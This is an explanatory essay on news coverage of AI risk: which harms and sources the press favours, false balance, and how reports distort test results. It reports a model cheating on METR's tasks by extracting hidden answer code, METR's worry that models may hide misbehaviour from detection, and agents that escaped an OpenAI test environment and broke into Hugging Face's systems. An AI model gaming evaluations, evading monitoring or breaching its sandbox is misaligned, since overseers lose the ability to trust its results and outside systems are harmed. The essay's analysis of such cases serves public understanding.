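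The ranking is also less precise than it looks. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly. When GPT-4o sorted the same harms, it scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it put 155 of them in a plainly irrelevant category. The researchers then kept only the six of twelve kinds of risk that it recognised best. The six they dropped include systems that fail or perform badly, so the table doesn't show whether such failures get more coverage than extinction. With this much error, the gap of one percentage point between content safety and existential risk may not reflect a real difference in coverage.

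Existential risk appeared most often in Europe and the Middle East, in 9.0 per cent of articles about harm, and least often in Africa. It was somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent). The sample has no articles from Latin America and includes only articles in English, which leaves out most of what people read in a country like India.

### One worry in two political versions

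The same three researchers looked more closely at national and political differences in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They used news from the same months and collected it in much the same way, but covered only the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They took their categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, scoring 0.90 against 300 harms the researchers had coded by hand.

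The researchers found 12,385 articles that reported harm. In South Africa, 44.6 per cent of these articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, compared with 37.3 per cent in the United States and 25.1 per cent in Israel. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, got the most attention in Australia and Britain, at about 38 per cent, and the least in the United States, at 31 per cent. Discrimination and toxic content came up most in Israel and South Africa. The researchers suggest that the conflicts in the Middle East and the legacy of apartheid may explain this, but admit that they lack the local expertise to account for such differences.

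The American part of the study covers 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. Right-leaning outlets wrote less about socioeconomic and environmental harms than left-leaning ones (25.7 against 36.7 per cent) and more about misuse (43.1 against 36.2 per cent). They also wrote more about discrimination and toxic content (36.1 against 24.9 per cent), but the two groups covered different cases. Right-leaning outlets wrote about Google's Gemini, which had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots they considered biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about police who arrested a woman eight months pregnant because a face-recognition program had wrongly matched her to a carjacking. The study puts all of these stories in the same risk category, but readers of the two groups of outlets would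 get very different ideas of who suffers from AI.

Left- and right-leaning outlets also differed in how they covered the failures and dangers of AI systems themselves. Left-leaning outlets stressed that the systems are unreliable and that users can easily get round their safeguards, while right-leaning outlets stressed mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilisation. This is weak evidence that the American right worries more about extinction, because Allaham and colleagues illustrate the contrast with quotations and don't count it, and right-leaning outlets supplied fewer than 500 of the articles. The slight rightward lean in the 27-country figures isn't independent support, since the team, the months and the sorting model were the same.

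### Drama in place of hype

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study in which João Magalhães and Rik Smit looked for the underlying message of AI coverage instead of counting topics. They studied *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023, and found fascination with ChatGPT but also considerable tension and uncertainty. They propose the term "mediated technological drama", meaning that newspapers present AI as a power struggle between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and that journalists take part in the struggle as well as reporting it. The drama includes comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, which appeared in all three papers.

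They found the same message throughout, that AI will change everything whether people like it or not, though nobody knows how. Magalhães thinks journalists have served the interests of the big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. He has a point, because an article can be full of criticism and never mention that a government or a company might decide not to build something. But a study of texts can't determine how much space those people deserve.

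Ranieri, in *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, assessed *Folha* much more harshly, judging the coverage in 104 articles from that paper and its rival *O Globo* to be superficial and uncritical, with little diversity of opinion. Both assessments of *Folha* could be right, because a lively report on a quarrel between regulators and companies may still explain nothing about the technology. But careful readers can disagree far more about whether an article is dramatic or superficial than about whether it mentions privacy.

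*AI Hype in Journalism*, the introduction to a special issue on the subject, treats hype as much more than a matter of tone. It argues that hype arises from newsroom routines, the algorithms of digital media and the authority of technical experts. If that is right, finding 208 soberly worded articles is only weak evidence against hype, but it is also hard to say what stronger evidence would be. Vicsek and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which their study could have found hype or found none.

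### Why the counts disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what each team left out. Allaham and colleagues ranked only the articles that reported harm, so they could not have found that coverage is mostly positive. A newspaper that printed ten favourable stories about new products and one about voice-cloning fraud would fit both their results and those of the Brause review.

The choice of outlets can reverse a result. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) uses an index of "AI anxiety", which measures how far headlines present AI as opaque and independent of humans, to compare 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Anxiety rose by about 11 per cent overall, but it rose by 61 per cent in the regional papers and fell by 7 per cent in the national ones, so a study of national papers alone would have found a decline. Language and region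 matter as well. Freie Universität Berlin (2026) describes a study by Bárbara Mota of 6,829 articles from twelve newspapers between 2010 and 2024, in which papers from the global North and South gave fundamentally different accounts of AI. Paywalls also affect which articles researchers study. Allaham and colleagues had to leave out most paywalled articles, while all three newspapers in the Vicsek study charge their readers.

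The measured share of coverage about AI safety depends on what researchers count, as the two studies by Allaham and colleagues show. In the 27-country study, 6.7 per cent of North American articles about harm mentioned existential risk. In the six-country study, 20.0 per cent of American articles about harm fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that also includes chatbots that are merely unreliable. A campaigner could quote either figure as the share of coverage about AI safety, making the press look neglectful with the first or attentive with the second.

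Vicsek and colleagues found caution in news coverage of AI even before ChatGPT's release. They suspect that "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's abilities with catastrophic consequences, increased afterwards. Their coding looked for grand positive claims, so a study that also counted grand negative ones might have produced different results for later years.

People disagree about hype partly because they use the word differently. Vicsek and colleagues counted excited language, while critics such as Nielsen mean that reporters repeat companies' claims without checking them, which they can do in calm prose. Critics still make this complaint. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the researcher Felix Simon says that journalists tend to take developers' claims at face value. None of the counts of tone or topic can show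 whether this is true, because none compares the articles with the evidence.

These studies suggest that coverage up to the end of 2024 leaned towards business, was mildly favourable to AI overall and usually used sober language, with extinction a minor theme. The finding about extinction is the most secure for this period, because the Vicsek and Allaham studies agree on it despite using different newspapers and methods.

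### Newer counts, and what no count shows

More recent samples show similar coverage. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, analysed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and found their tone mostly neutral to positive. Coverage jumped in October 2024 and January 2025, around major AI developments, and gradually declined towards the middle of 2025. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) studied articles about generative AI in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* and found that societal and economic effects came up most often, much as in the 27-country study. None of these samples extends to September 2026, when the news carried many warnings of extinction, so the figure of 7 per cent can't be taken to describe the press today.

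Even an up-to-date count would have the weakness that Entman saw in tallies, since a passing mention of extinction in the last paragraph would count as much as a full investigation. Counts of headlines leave out the body of the article, even when it corrects the headline. Counts also don't measure accuracy, so a careful report of the shutdown test and a sensational one each add one article to the existential row if both mention loss of control.

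## Whose voices are heard, and whose are missing?

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets and found that 33 per cent of the unique sources came from industry, more than from any other group, and 17 per cent from academia. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), adds that most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. Industry sources outnumbered government sources six to one, and 12 per cent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The press release presents the 33 per cent as a share of articles, although Nielsen gives it as a share of sources.

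Many of the academics who appear in the news have ties to companies, although academics are the obvious independent voices. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* searched 114 news outlets from 1980 to September 2019 for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16 per cent with industry ties received 64.8 per cent of the news mentions, but only 18.3 per cent of the citations in scholarly work. In each country ten people accounted for at least 70 per cent of the mentions, while more than half of the academics had none. It is uncertain whether industry ties lead to more coverage, because companies also hire academics who are already famous.

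### More recent counts

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined AI coverage in *The New York Times* from January to March 2024. Of the people the newspaper quoted, 67 per cent worked in the commercial technology industry. Of the people it mentioned, 3.5 per cent came from civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups. Barakat doesn't say how many articles she read, so it's hard to know how reliable these figures are. They also cover all kinds of AI stories, including lawsuits and product launches, for which an executive is a natural source.

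In a Spanish count with a clearer basis, *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?*, Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández (2026) found 529 sources in 311 articles with AI in the headline, published by *El País* and *El Mundo* in the first half of 2025. About 49 per cent were executives, consultants or others from the private sector, 31 per cent were academics and 13 per cent came from government. Business was the largest group in all three counts, but these numbers can't show whether industry's share has grown since 2018, because the Spanish business category is broader than Barakat's and the British study counted unique sources.

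Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* is the widest count, covering 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 outlets and 37 markets. OpenAI had 22 per cent of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic had 4 per cent. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI had a 33 per cent share, Musk 27 per cent and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 4 per cent. Carma is a communications consultancy that sells media monitoring to companies that want to compare their publicity. Its figures measure visibility, so a lawsuit against OpenAI would raise the company's share just as an interview with Altman would. Still, they suggest that Anthropic's effort to present itself as the cautious company brought it little attention in 2025. The count does not cover September 2026, when warnings from Anthropic's own staff made headlines.

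### Women, disciplines and countries

Women made up 27 per cent of the sources in the two Spanish newspapers. Their share fell to 19 per cent in strictly technological stories and rose to 37 per cent in stories about health and 40 per cent in stories about education. An earlier study, *Women who speak about Artificial Intelligence in the Spanish digital press (2017-2021)*, put the figure at 24 per cent, so little had changed. Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández cite an international monitoring project in which women were a similar share, about 29 per cent, of the people in Spanish news of all kinds.

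*Inteligencia artificial y género en la prensa chilena* (Humeres, Vega-Poblete and colleagues, 2026) searched 12,531 articles from four Chilean newspapers for words that refer to men or women. Words for men appeared 2.4 times as often as words for women. The researchers then read a selection closely and found that reporters tended to present men as founders and strategists, and to connect women with education, regulation and ethics. Reporters also listed the qualifications of women experts while taking men's expertise for granted.

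*Four biases that leave under-represented groups out of GenAI-assisted journalism* reports an analysis by the consultancy AKAS of 5 million online articles from 2023. The English-language press quoted five men (Musk, Altman, Geoffrey Hinton, Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman) eight times as often as all 42 women on *Time* magazine's list of 100 influential people in AI. But four of the five men ran or helped to found large companies, so the comparison partly reflects who runs the industry.

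It's hard to say how much of the gender gap reporters create themselves. Women were 6 per cent of the 300 academics in the Reuters Institute's sample and got 6.7 per cent of the mentions, so reporters did not add to the imbalance but did little to correct it. Reporters have more women to choose from in stories about AI's effects on society, because women lead many of the research groups that study those effects. The reporter's sex also makes some difference. The Persistent's *When An Expert Is Needed, Media Still Quotes Mostly Men* reports that women worldwide were 29 per cent of the sources in stories by women in 2025 and 24 per cent in stories by men. In the Spanish sample, men signed 59 per cent of the articles and women 15 per cent.

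None of these counts measures how often journalists quote social scientists, so complaints about missing disciplines rest mainly on examples. There is also little evidence about countries. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) points out that the vast majority of studies use only American or British news. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) claims to be the first study of how the Brazilian press covers AI. Carma found the Chinese model DeepSeek in 19 per cent of all coverage, second only to ChatGPT, but the six leaders whose shares Carma gives all run American companies.

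### Why reporters call the companies

Companies are easy to reach and answer quickly. A British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute that they received at least one email a day mentioning AI. Some of the journalists the institute interviewed said they regularly wrote stories from press releases, while others denied doing so. University press offices mostly can't match companies' publicity efforts.

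Deadlines also favour people who have already proved quotable. One journalist admitted that broadcasters who find somebody with "a plausible manner" tend to keep calling that person for too long. Other journalists take quotations from rival outlets. A tabloid reporter described rewriting material someone else had gathered as "bridging the line with stealing". One interview with an executive can therefore supply a dozen articles and be counted as a source in each. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes the view that shallow or sensational technology stories take fewer resources to produce and often attract more readers.

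Companies also choose when there will be news. Carma found that positive coverage rose around model launches, conferences and investment announcements, then faded. On launch day the company has an executive ready to talk, while an independent researcher may not have used the product yet. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles relying only on company sources tend to be more favourable.

Longer investigations depend on access. Steven Levy, a veteran technology writer, told the Columbia Journalism Review that Microsoft invited him in because he had a long history with the company. His article was mostly about Microsoft's success, but he asked for interviews about conduct that competition authorities were investigating, and he printed things that the company would not have chosen. So a reporter who is given access can still be critical. But a newcomer is less likely to be invited and may be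 more afraid of losing access.

### Do the builders know best?

Reporters also assume that the people who build AI understand it best. The science writer Philip Ball criticizes this assumption in Prospect, where he discusses Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic in 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Ball saw many columns about Coxon's warning but very little questioning of its source. He thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose work nobody else can understand, and that political and cultural commentators are poorly equipped to challenge it.

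Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In this account, reporters are amazed by people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom. Reporters ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". A critic in that box is presented as someone who always disagrees, so readers may discount the criticism before hearing the reasons for it.

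Barakat's examples from *The New York Times* support Bender. Some articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". One reported the concerns of "civil society groups and academics" without naming any of them. Barakat chose these examples and didn't count how often such wording occurred, but they show how a writer can rank one expert below another with a single adjective.

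Ball is most convincing about claims that AI builders make outside their own field. Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, suspects that today's systems have some form of awareness. Ball says very few cognitive scientists agree. Anil Seth of the University of Sussex, for example, disagrees with Hinton and thinks people see consciousness in chatbots because they associate it with language and intelligence. Hinton's prize gives him no special authority on consciousness. Similarly, people don't learn how parliaments or labour markets will respond to a model by training it.

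AI developers have evidence about their models that outsiders can't see, and their employees can also describe what colleagues say to one another. In posts quoted by Prospect, Coxon reported a sincere fear among AI developers that their technology could wipe out humanity within this decade. He is a good witness to what they believe, even if he is no better placed than many others to judge whether they are right. A reporter who doesn't separate those two questions will either give him too much authority or dismiss him altogether.

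Some insiders also speak against their employers' interests. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI. Evan Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent. Ball, like Bender and Hanna in their book, thinks that doomers end up advertising the technology too. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, goes further and argues that the industry's apocalyptic claims conceal reactionary aims. It is reasonable to suspect this of a chief executive who is raising money, but less reasonable to suspect it of a junior employee who resigns. Resigning is good evidence that the employee is sincere, but poor evidence that a figure such as 10 per cent is right.

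Several journalists worry that the press will make the opposite mistake of taking the people building AI too lightly. The Columbia Journalism Review cites Casey Newton's argument that sceptics play down AI's capabilities at their own risk. It also reports that Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* urges people outside the industry to join the discussion of artificial general intelligence. Rothman and Bender would probably disagree about how seriously to take the technology, but both want more people to take part in the discussion.

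### What sources believe

Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher, complains in *The Media Is Failing Us* that reporters quote people without explaining the beliefs behind their warnings. Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which favours using technology to redesign human beings; effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good; and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. According to Torres, the movements share the hope that superintelligent AI will help create "posthuman" beings who spread through the universe.

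Torres argues that every major company racing to build superintelligence emerged from the TESCREAL movement, and that prominent people who warn about misaligned AI belong to it too. If "aligned" means aligned with TESCREAL values, Torres says, success would probably mean that posthumans replace the human species. Readers who hear that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone assume that an aligned one would keep people safe. Reporters who don't know about the movement's values won't know to ask sources what kind of future they want.

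The article gives reporters good reason to ask that question. But a belief's origin doesn't show whether it is true, and a longtermist can be right about what a model did in a test. The label also covers people with opposed aims. Torres's examples of people the press keeps quoting include Nate Soares, who wants a treaty to stop the companies from building superintelligence. Torres describes an existential risk as, in essence, anything that would prevent a cosmic posthuman utopia, but people with no interest in colonising space also want to avoid extinction.

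Some press coverage has mentioned these ties. Torres names Kelsey Piper, Shakeel Hashim and Ezra Klein as journalists who know the movement. In October 2026, Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* described rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists as being everywhere among both AI developers and the people warning about AI.

A short description would often be enough, such as "Soares, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence". Critics need one too. Torres was active in the movement from 2009 to 2019, which gives the criticism some authority, but Torres also has a stake in it. In *Humor and Dread*, Torres (2026) announces talks about founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and mentions a forthcoming book on the movement.

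### What other people would add

The journalist Karen Hao said on Bender's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that many reporters still think they are covering a technology. She argued that they are really covering the people and money behind it, as on any other beat. Reporters who accept this have reason to interview people who have never built AI systems.

Social scientists can ask who gains power, and historians can supply precedents. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Ball's essay that regulators who build rules around "a future fantasy" will neglect the hard work of governing existing technology. Interviewed by Hedges in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore connects the plans of Silicon Valley's leaders with the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century. These comments help readers consider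 who should decide what companies may build, but not how likely extinction is.

Security engineers know what happens after someone finds a weakness in software. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* reports that in October 2026 the security company Wiz said it had used AI tools from Google and OpenAI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70 per cent of the web. Developers quickly released a repair, but hacking attempts still surged once the flaws were public, and four European governments temporarily took several official websites offline. An engineer who maintains websites can add to an AI researcher's account of how a model finds such flaws by explaining why sites stay vulnerable until the thousands of organisations running them install the repair.

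The same article discusses Section 230, the American law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. Its paragraph on this law may be the most useful in the story for someone a chatbot has harmed. A lawyer could tell readers whether the protection extends to text written by a company's own chatbot, and so whether an injured user could sue.

Workers can report changes that don't yet show up in statistics. Journalists are among the workers affected, and Schenwar (2026) writes in *We're Already Living Through Journalism's Dystopian Future* that AI is "devouring our industry" and making factual information harder to reach. Journalists can publish their own complaints, but the low-paid Kenyan workers in Hao's book needed a reporter to find them.

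People who live near AI data centres have their own questions about AI. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece, describes strong opposition from residents of Box Elder County, Utah, to a data centre that the businessman Kevin O'Leary plans there. It also cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. MediaJustice's *Media Capture* (2026), a report for organisers and communities of colour, says the media are not covering such fights honestly. MediaJustice is a campaign group that wants to win those fights, so reporters should check its claims as they would a company's, which they can do by going to Box Elder County and asking people there.

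Researchers in other countries can correct assumptions that seem universal in London or New York. Humeres and colleagues cite recent studies in which newspapers in the global South, including Chile's, described AI more optimistically after ChatGPT appeared, while those in the North were more critical. An American reporter who writes that "the world" fears AI may be describing only the American press. Some of these researchers now reach audiences directly through public events.

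### A wider range of voices or false balance?

Adding voices can also mislead. False balance means giving a fringe view the same weight as a well-supported one. Broadcasters did this when they paired one climate scientist with one person who denied that humans were warming the planet, which made the two positions look equally well supported to viewers when they were not.

This problem arises when two sources give conflicting answers to the same question and the reporter must decide how much space each deserves. Most of the people in the examples above don't create it, because they answer different questions. A resident of Box Elder County who objects to a data centre isn't disputing anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction, so the reporter doesn't have to weigh one against the other.

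On some questions about AI, reporters can decide fairly confidently how much weight to give each side. An article that gave Hinton and Seth equal weight on whether chatbots are aware, without mentioning that most cognitive scientists side with Seth, would be falsely balanced. So would an article that gave equal weight to El Louadi's statement that AI systems never act on their own initiative and METR's account of agents joining an unsanctioned attack.

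Whether AI could permanently escape human control is a much harder question. Specialists are split, and the size of the split depends on whom a reporter counts as a specialist. Polls of researchers at AI companies, cognitive scientists and political scientists could produce three different majorities. Choosing whom to count is therefore part of the dispute, and it is the part Bender objects to.

Each side can also see the other as the fringe. Reletter's *AI Panic*, a directory entry for a newsletter hostile to "AI doomers", lists an article that accuses the documentary *The AI Doc* of false balance. The complaint is presumably that the film gave the doomers too much weight, while Bender thinks critics of the industry get too little. A reporter can't satisfy both by quoting each side equally.

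It helps to divide the argument into separate claims. Suppose one source says that a model switched off its monitoring program and that models like it will eventually take over, and another source denies both. The test records can settle the first claim, and a reporter who has seen them should say who is right. The second claim is a prediction that no record can settle, so the reporter can give each source's main reason, say which experts tend to agree with it, and ask both sources what evidence in the next year or two would change their minds.

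## How does a technical result become a misleading story?

Test records can settle what a model did, but most people who read about a test never see them. They see a number or phrase that is left after several writers have shortened the account. A result usually goes from the test into a technical document, then into an announcement, a first news report, other outlets' rewrites of that report, and social media posts. The story can come out wrong even if nobody lies, because writers tend to drop qualifications, such as what the testers let the model use or how sure they were of the result.

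### How a score lost its footnote

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that built the test, describes how OpenAI's new model did in September 2026 with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work.

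ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each of two harnesses, producing twelve scores that ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent. The best score with the Standard harness was 62.7 per cent.

Company documents are where detail starts to get lost. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the best score across all levels of effort, so readers can't see how much the scores vary. Technical reports can leave out even more. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes two Stanford researchers who checked Astra's system card, the technical report released with a model, to see how OpenAI had tested how often the model makes things up. They found "barely any details", and couldn't even tell how many questions the test contained.

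OpenAI opens its announcement by saying that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9 per cent. It mentions the harness only in a footnote, which says that OpenAI changed two settings "to better match real-world performance" and leaves out the 62.7 per cent score. A table on the same page lists Astra's 99.9 per cent beside the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, scored with the Standard harness.

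Many first reports repeated that comparison. The Next Web admits that its own launch story did so without the caveat, and that a follow-up described Astra as matching humans on the same basis. Reporters who wanted to check the figures had little time, and the figures kept changing. The draft that OpenAI sent to the press before the launch gave 98.6 per cent. *Fortune* later compared archived copies of the launch page and found that five figures had changed after publication. The stated rate of made-up answers for Astra went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back, so a figure that a reporter had copied correctly could be out of date by the evening.

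The last step happens in rewritten reports and social media posts. A writer who works from another outlet's story may never open the launch page or read its footnotes. Someone who then sees "99.9% against 7.8%" in a post has no sign that anything is missing.

One sentence would have corrected the story: "Astra scored 99.9 per cent with memory features that OpenAI designed, and 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, where its predecessor scored 7.8 per cent." An eightfold improvement is still remarkable, so the accurate version would have made a good story too.

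OpenAI has a reasonable defence of its harness. Any developer can use the features involved, and a test that switches them off may understate what customers will get. The company had made this argument in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). But if the two settings tripled OpenAI's scores, Sol would presumably have scored much higher than 7.8 per cent with them too, which counts against the September table.

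The Next Web says that OpenAI used the result to declare an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated in September that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

Some writers reported the score accurately on launch day. Buntz's (2026) headline put the standard score first and mentioned the adapter: *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, gave the 99.9 per cent, both harnesses and their costs in one sentence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains both harnesses too. It is useful to check what conditions produced each score and whether the number beside it came from the same ones. In 2022 Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, included reporting performance figures without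 uncertainty or caveats in a list of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism.

### Three estimates that the tester didn't trust

METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Its tests estimate a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. METR gives the model more than a hundred software tasks that take skilled people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. The result is given in hours, meaning the time a person would need for the task. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, it doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

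Sol kept breaking the rules. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

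The upper end of the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work. The last estimate is far beyond the longest tasks in the set, so it comes from extending a trend past the data. METR said it considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models.

The press handled this better than it handled the Astra score. R&D World reported all three estimates, along with the huge interval and METR's refusal to endorse any of them. Transformer put the uncertainty in its headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and explained it with the example of a bathroom scale. If the scale shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots, you stop trusting it.

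The headlines left out smaller conditions instead. According to The Decoder's headline, Sol cheated on software tests "more than any model before it". METR's claim was narrower. METR compared Sol only with public models it had tested on one particular harness, and counted only the cheating it detected. It also warned that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A suitable sentence would have been "METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it has tested this way, and says it can't give a reliable estimate of the model's abilities."

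A model that hides its cheating would be caught less often, so it would look more honest. METR says it could become more worried about future models that misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A headline that ranks models by how often they were caught cheating leads readers to find a low number reassuring.

Reporters could also have qualified the word "independent". OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it also says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public material. METR disclosed this in the post's first lines and a footnote. For results like these, reporters should give the range before the best estimate and include the tester's opinion of the number.

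### Who found the enzymes?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in biology. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said that the company's model Claude had done the work "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a natural defence system in bacteria that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed short repeated pieces of DNA beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments. The article also says that nobody knows what the system does, that no outside scientists had reviewed the paper,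 and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary".

This was a careful first report, but it depended on Anthropic for almost everything. Even the praise from Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, came in remarks that Anthropic released. A reader could easily mistake such a quotation for an independent check.

Four days later *The New York Times* published a different account, which *The Irish Times* reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched work his group had been sharing with Claude. According to The Insider's Russian summary of the report, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and the related RNA molecules more than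 a year before the report. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and papers to Claude, and worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier *published* work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. The first point doesn't contradict Mestre, because his work was unpublished. Dated notes and drafts could show whether his group's work came first, which could be true even if his material never influenced Claude. Whether it did is much harder to check, because outsiders would need to see the training data.

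"Novel" meant new to the published record as far as Anthropic knew, but that condition was dropped. On 23 September, a reporter could have written, "Anthropic says it knows of no earlier published description, but no scientist outside the company has confirmed that the system is new or that Claude found it independently." After 27 September, a reporter also needed to include Mestre's claim and the company's denial. Yet on 29 September, the summary line of *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) still called the work a major advance because the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own". The summary stated this as fact, although the headline attributed the claim of a discovery to Anthropic.

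Sceptical coverage can also misstate a result. A Los Angeles Times column critical of the industry, *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), described Anthropic's result as "the development of new enzymes", but Anthropic had claimed to have found a system that already existed in nature.

The best protection would have been to call a specialist the company hadn't chosen, ideally one working on the same family of enzymes, who might have heard of the Copenhagen group. In their list, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating company researchers as neutral and against reusing the language of press releases. "Discovered" was an example of such language until someone outside the company had checked the claim.

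### "Gone rogue"

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI titled its first statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident", while the BBC's headline began "OpenAI says its AI went rogue". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions both. OpenAI's title is more misleading because it suggests that the two companies had joined forces against an intruder.

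Other outlets used language similar to the BBC's. *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?* (Newport, 2026) collects examples from the first week, including The Hill's report that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" and the Associated Press's description of a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned about the technology. *The New York Times* later wrote of "A.I. bots going rogue and independently spearheading a cyberattack". The headline of McGee's (2026) column in The Free Press, *Here Comes 'Death by AI'*, went further than the column itself, in which McGee concedes that death by AI "isn't really a thing" yet.

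Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks this language is part of a long tradition of misleading human metaphors in AI, from "thinking" to "understanding". In remarks quoted by the Los Angeles Times, she objects to describing agents as escaping from cages, then scheming and colluding, and says "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". The word "rogue" suggests a motive, because a rogue employee has loyalties and decides to betray them, and it makes the employer look like the victim.

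Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, calls this framing convenient for the company because it removes responsibility while making the product look powerful. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026), a scholar of technology law says that such headlines suggest the companies could have done little, and argues that anyone who fails to specify a program's limits shouldn't be surprised when it tries every way to reach its goal.

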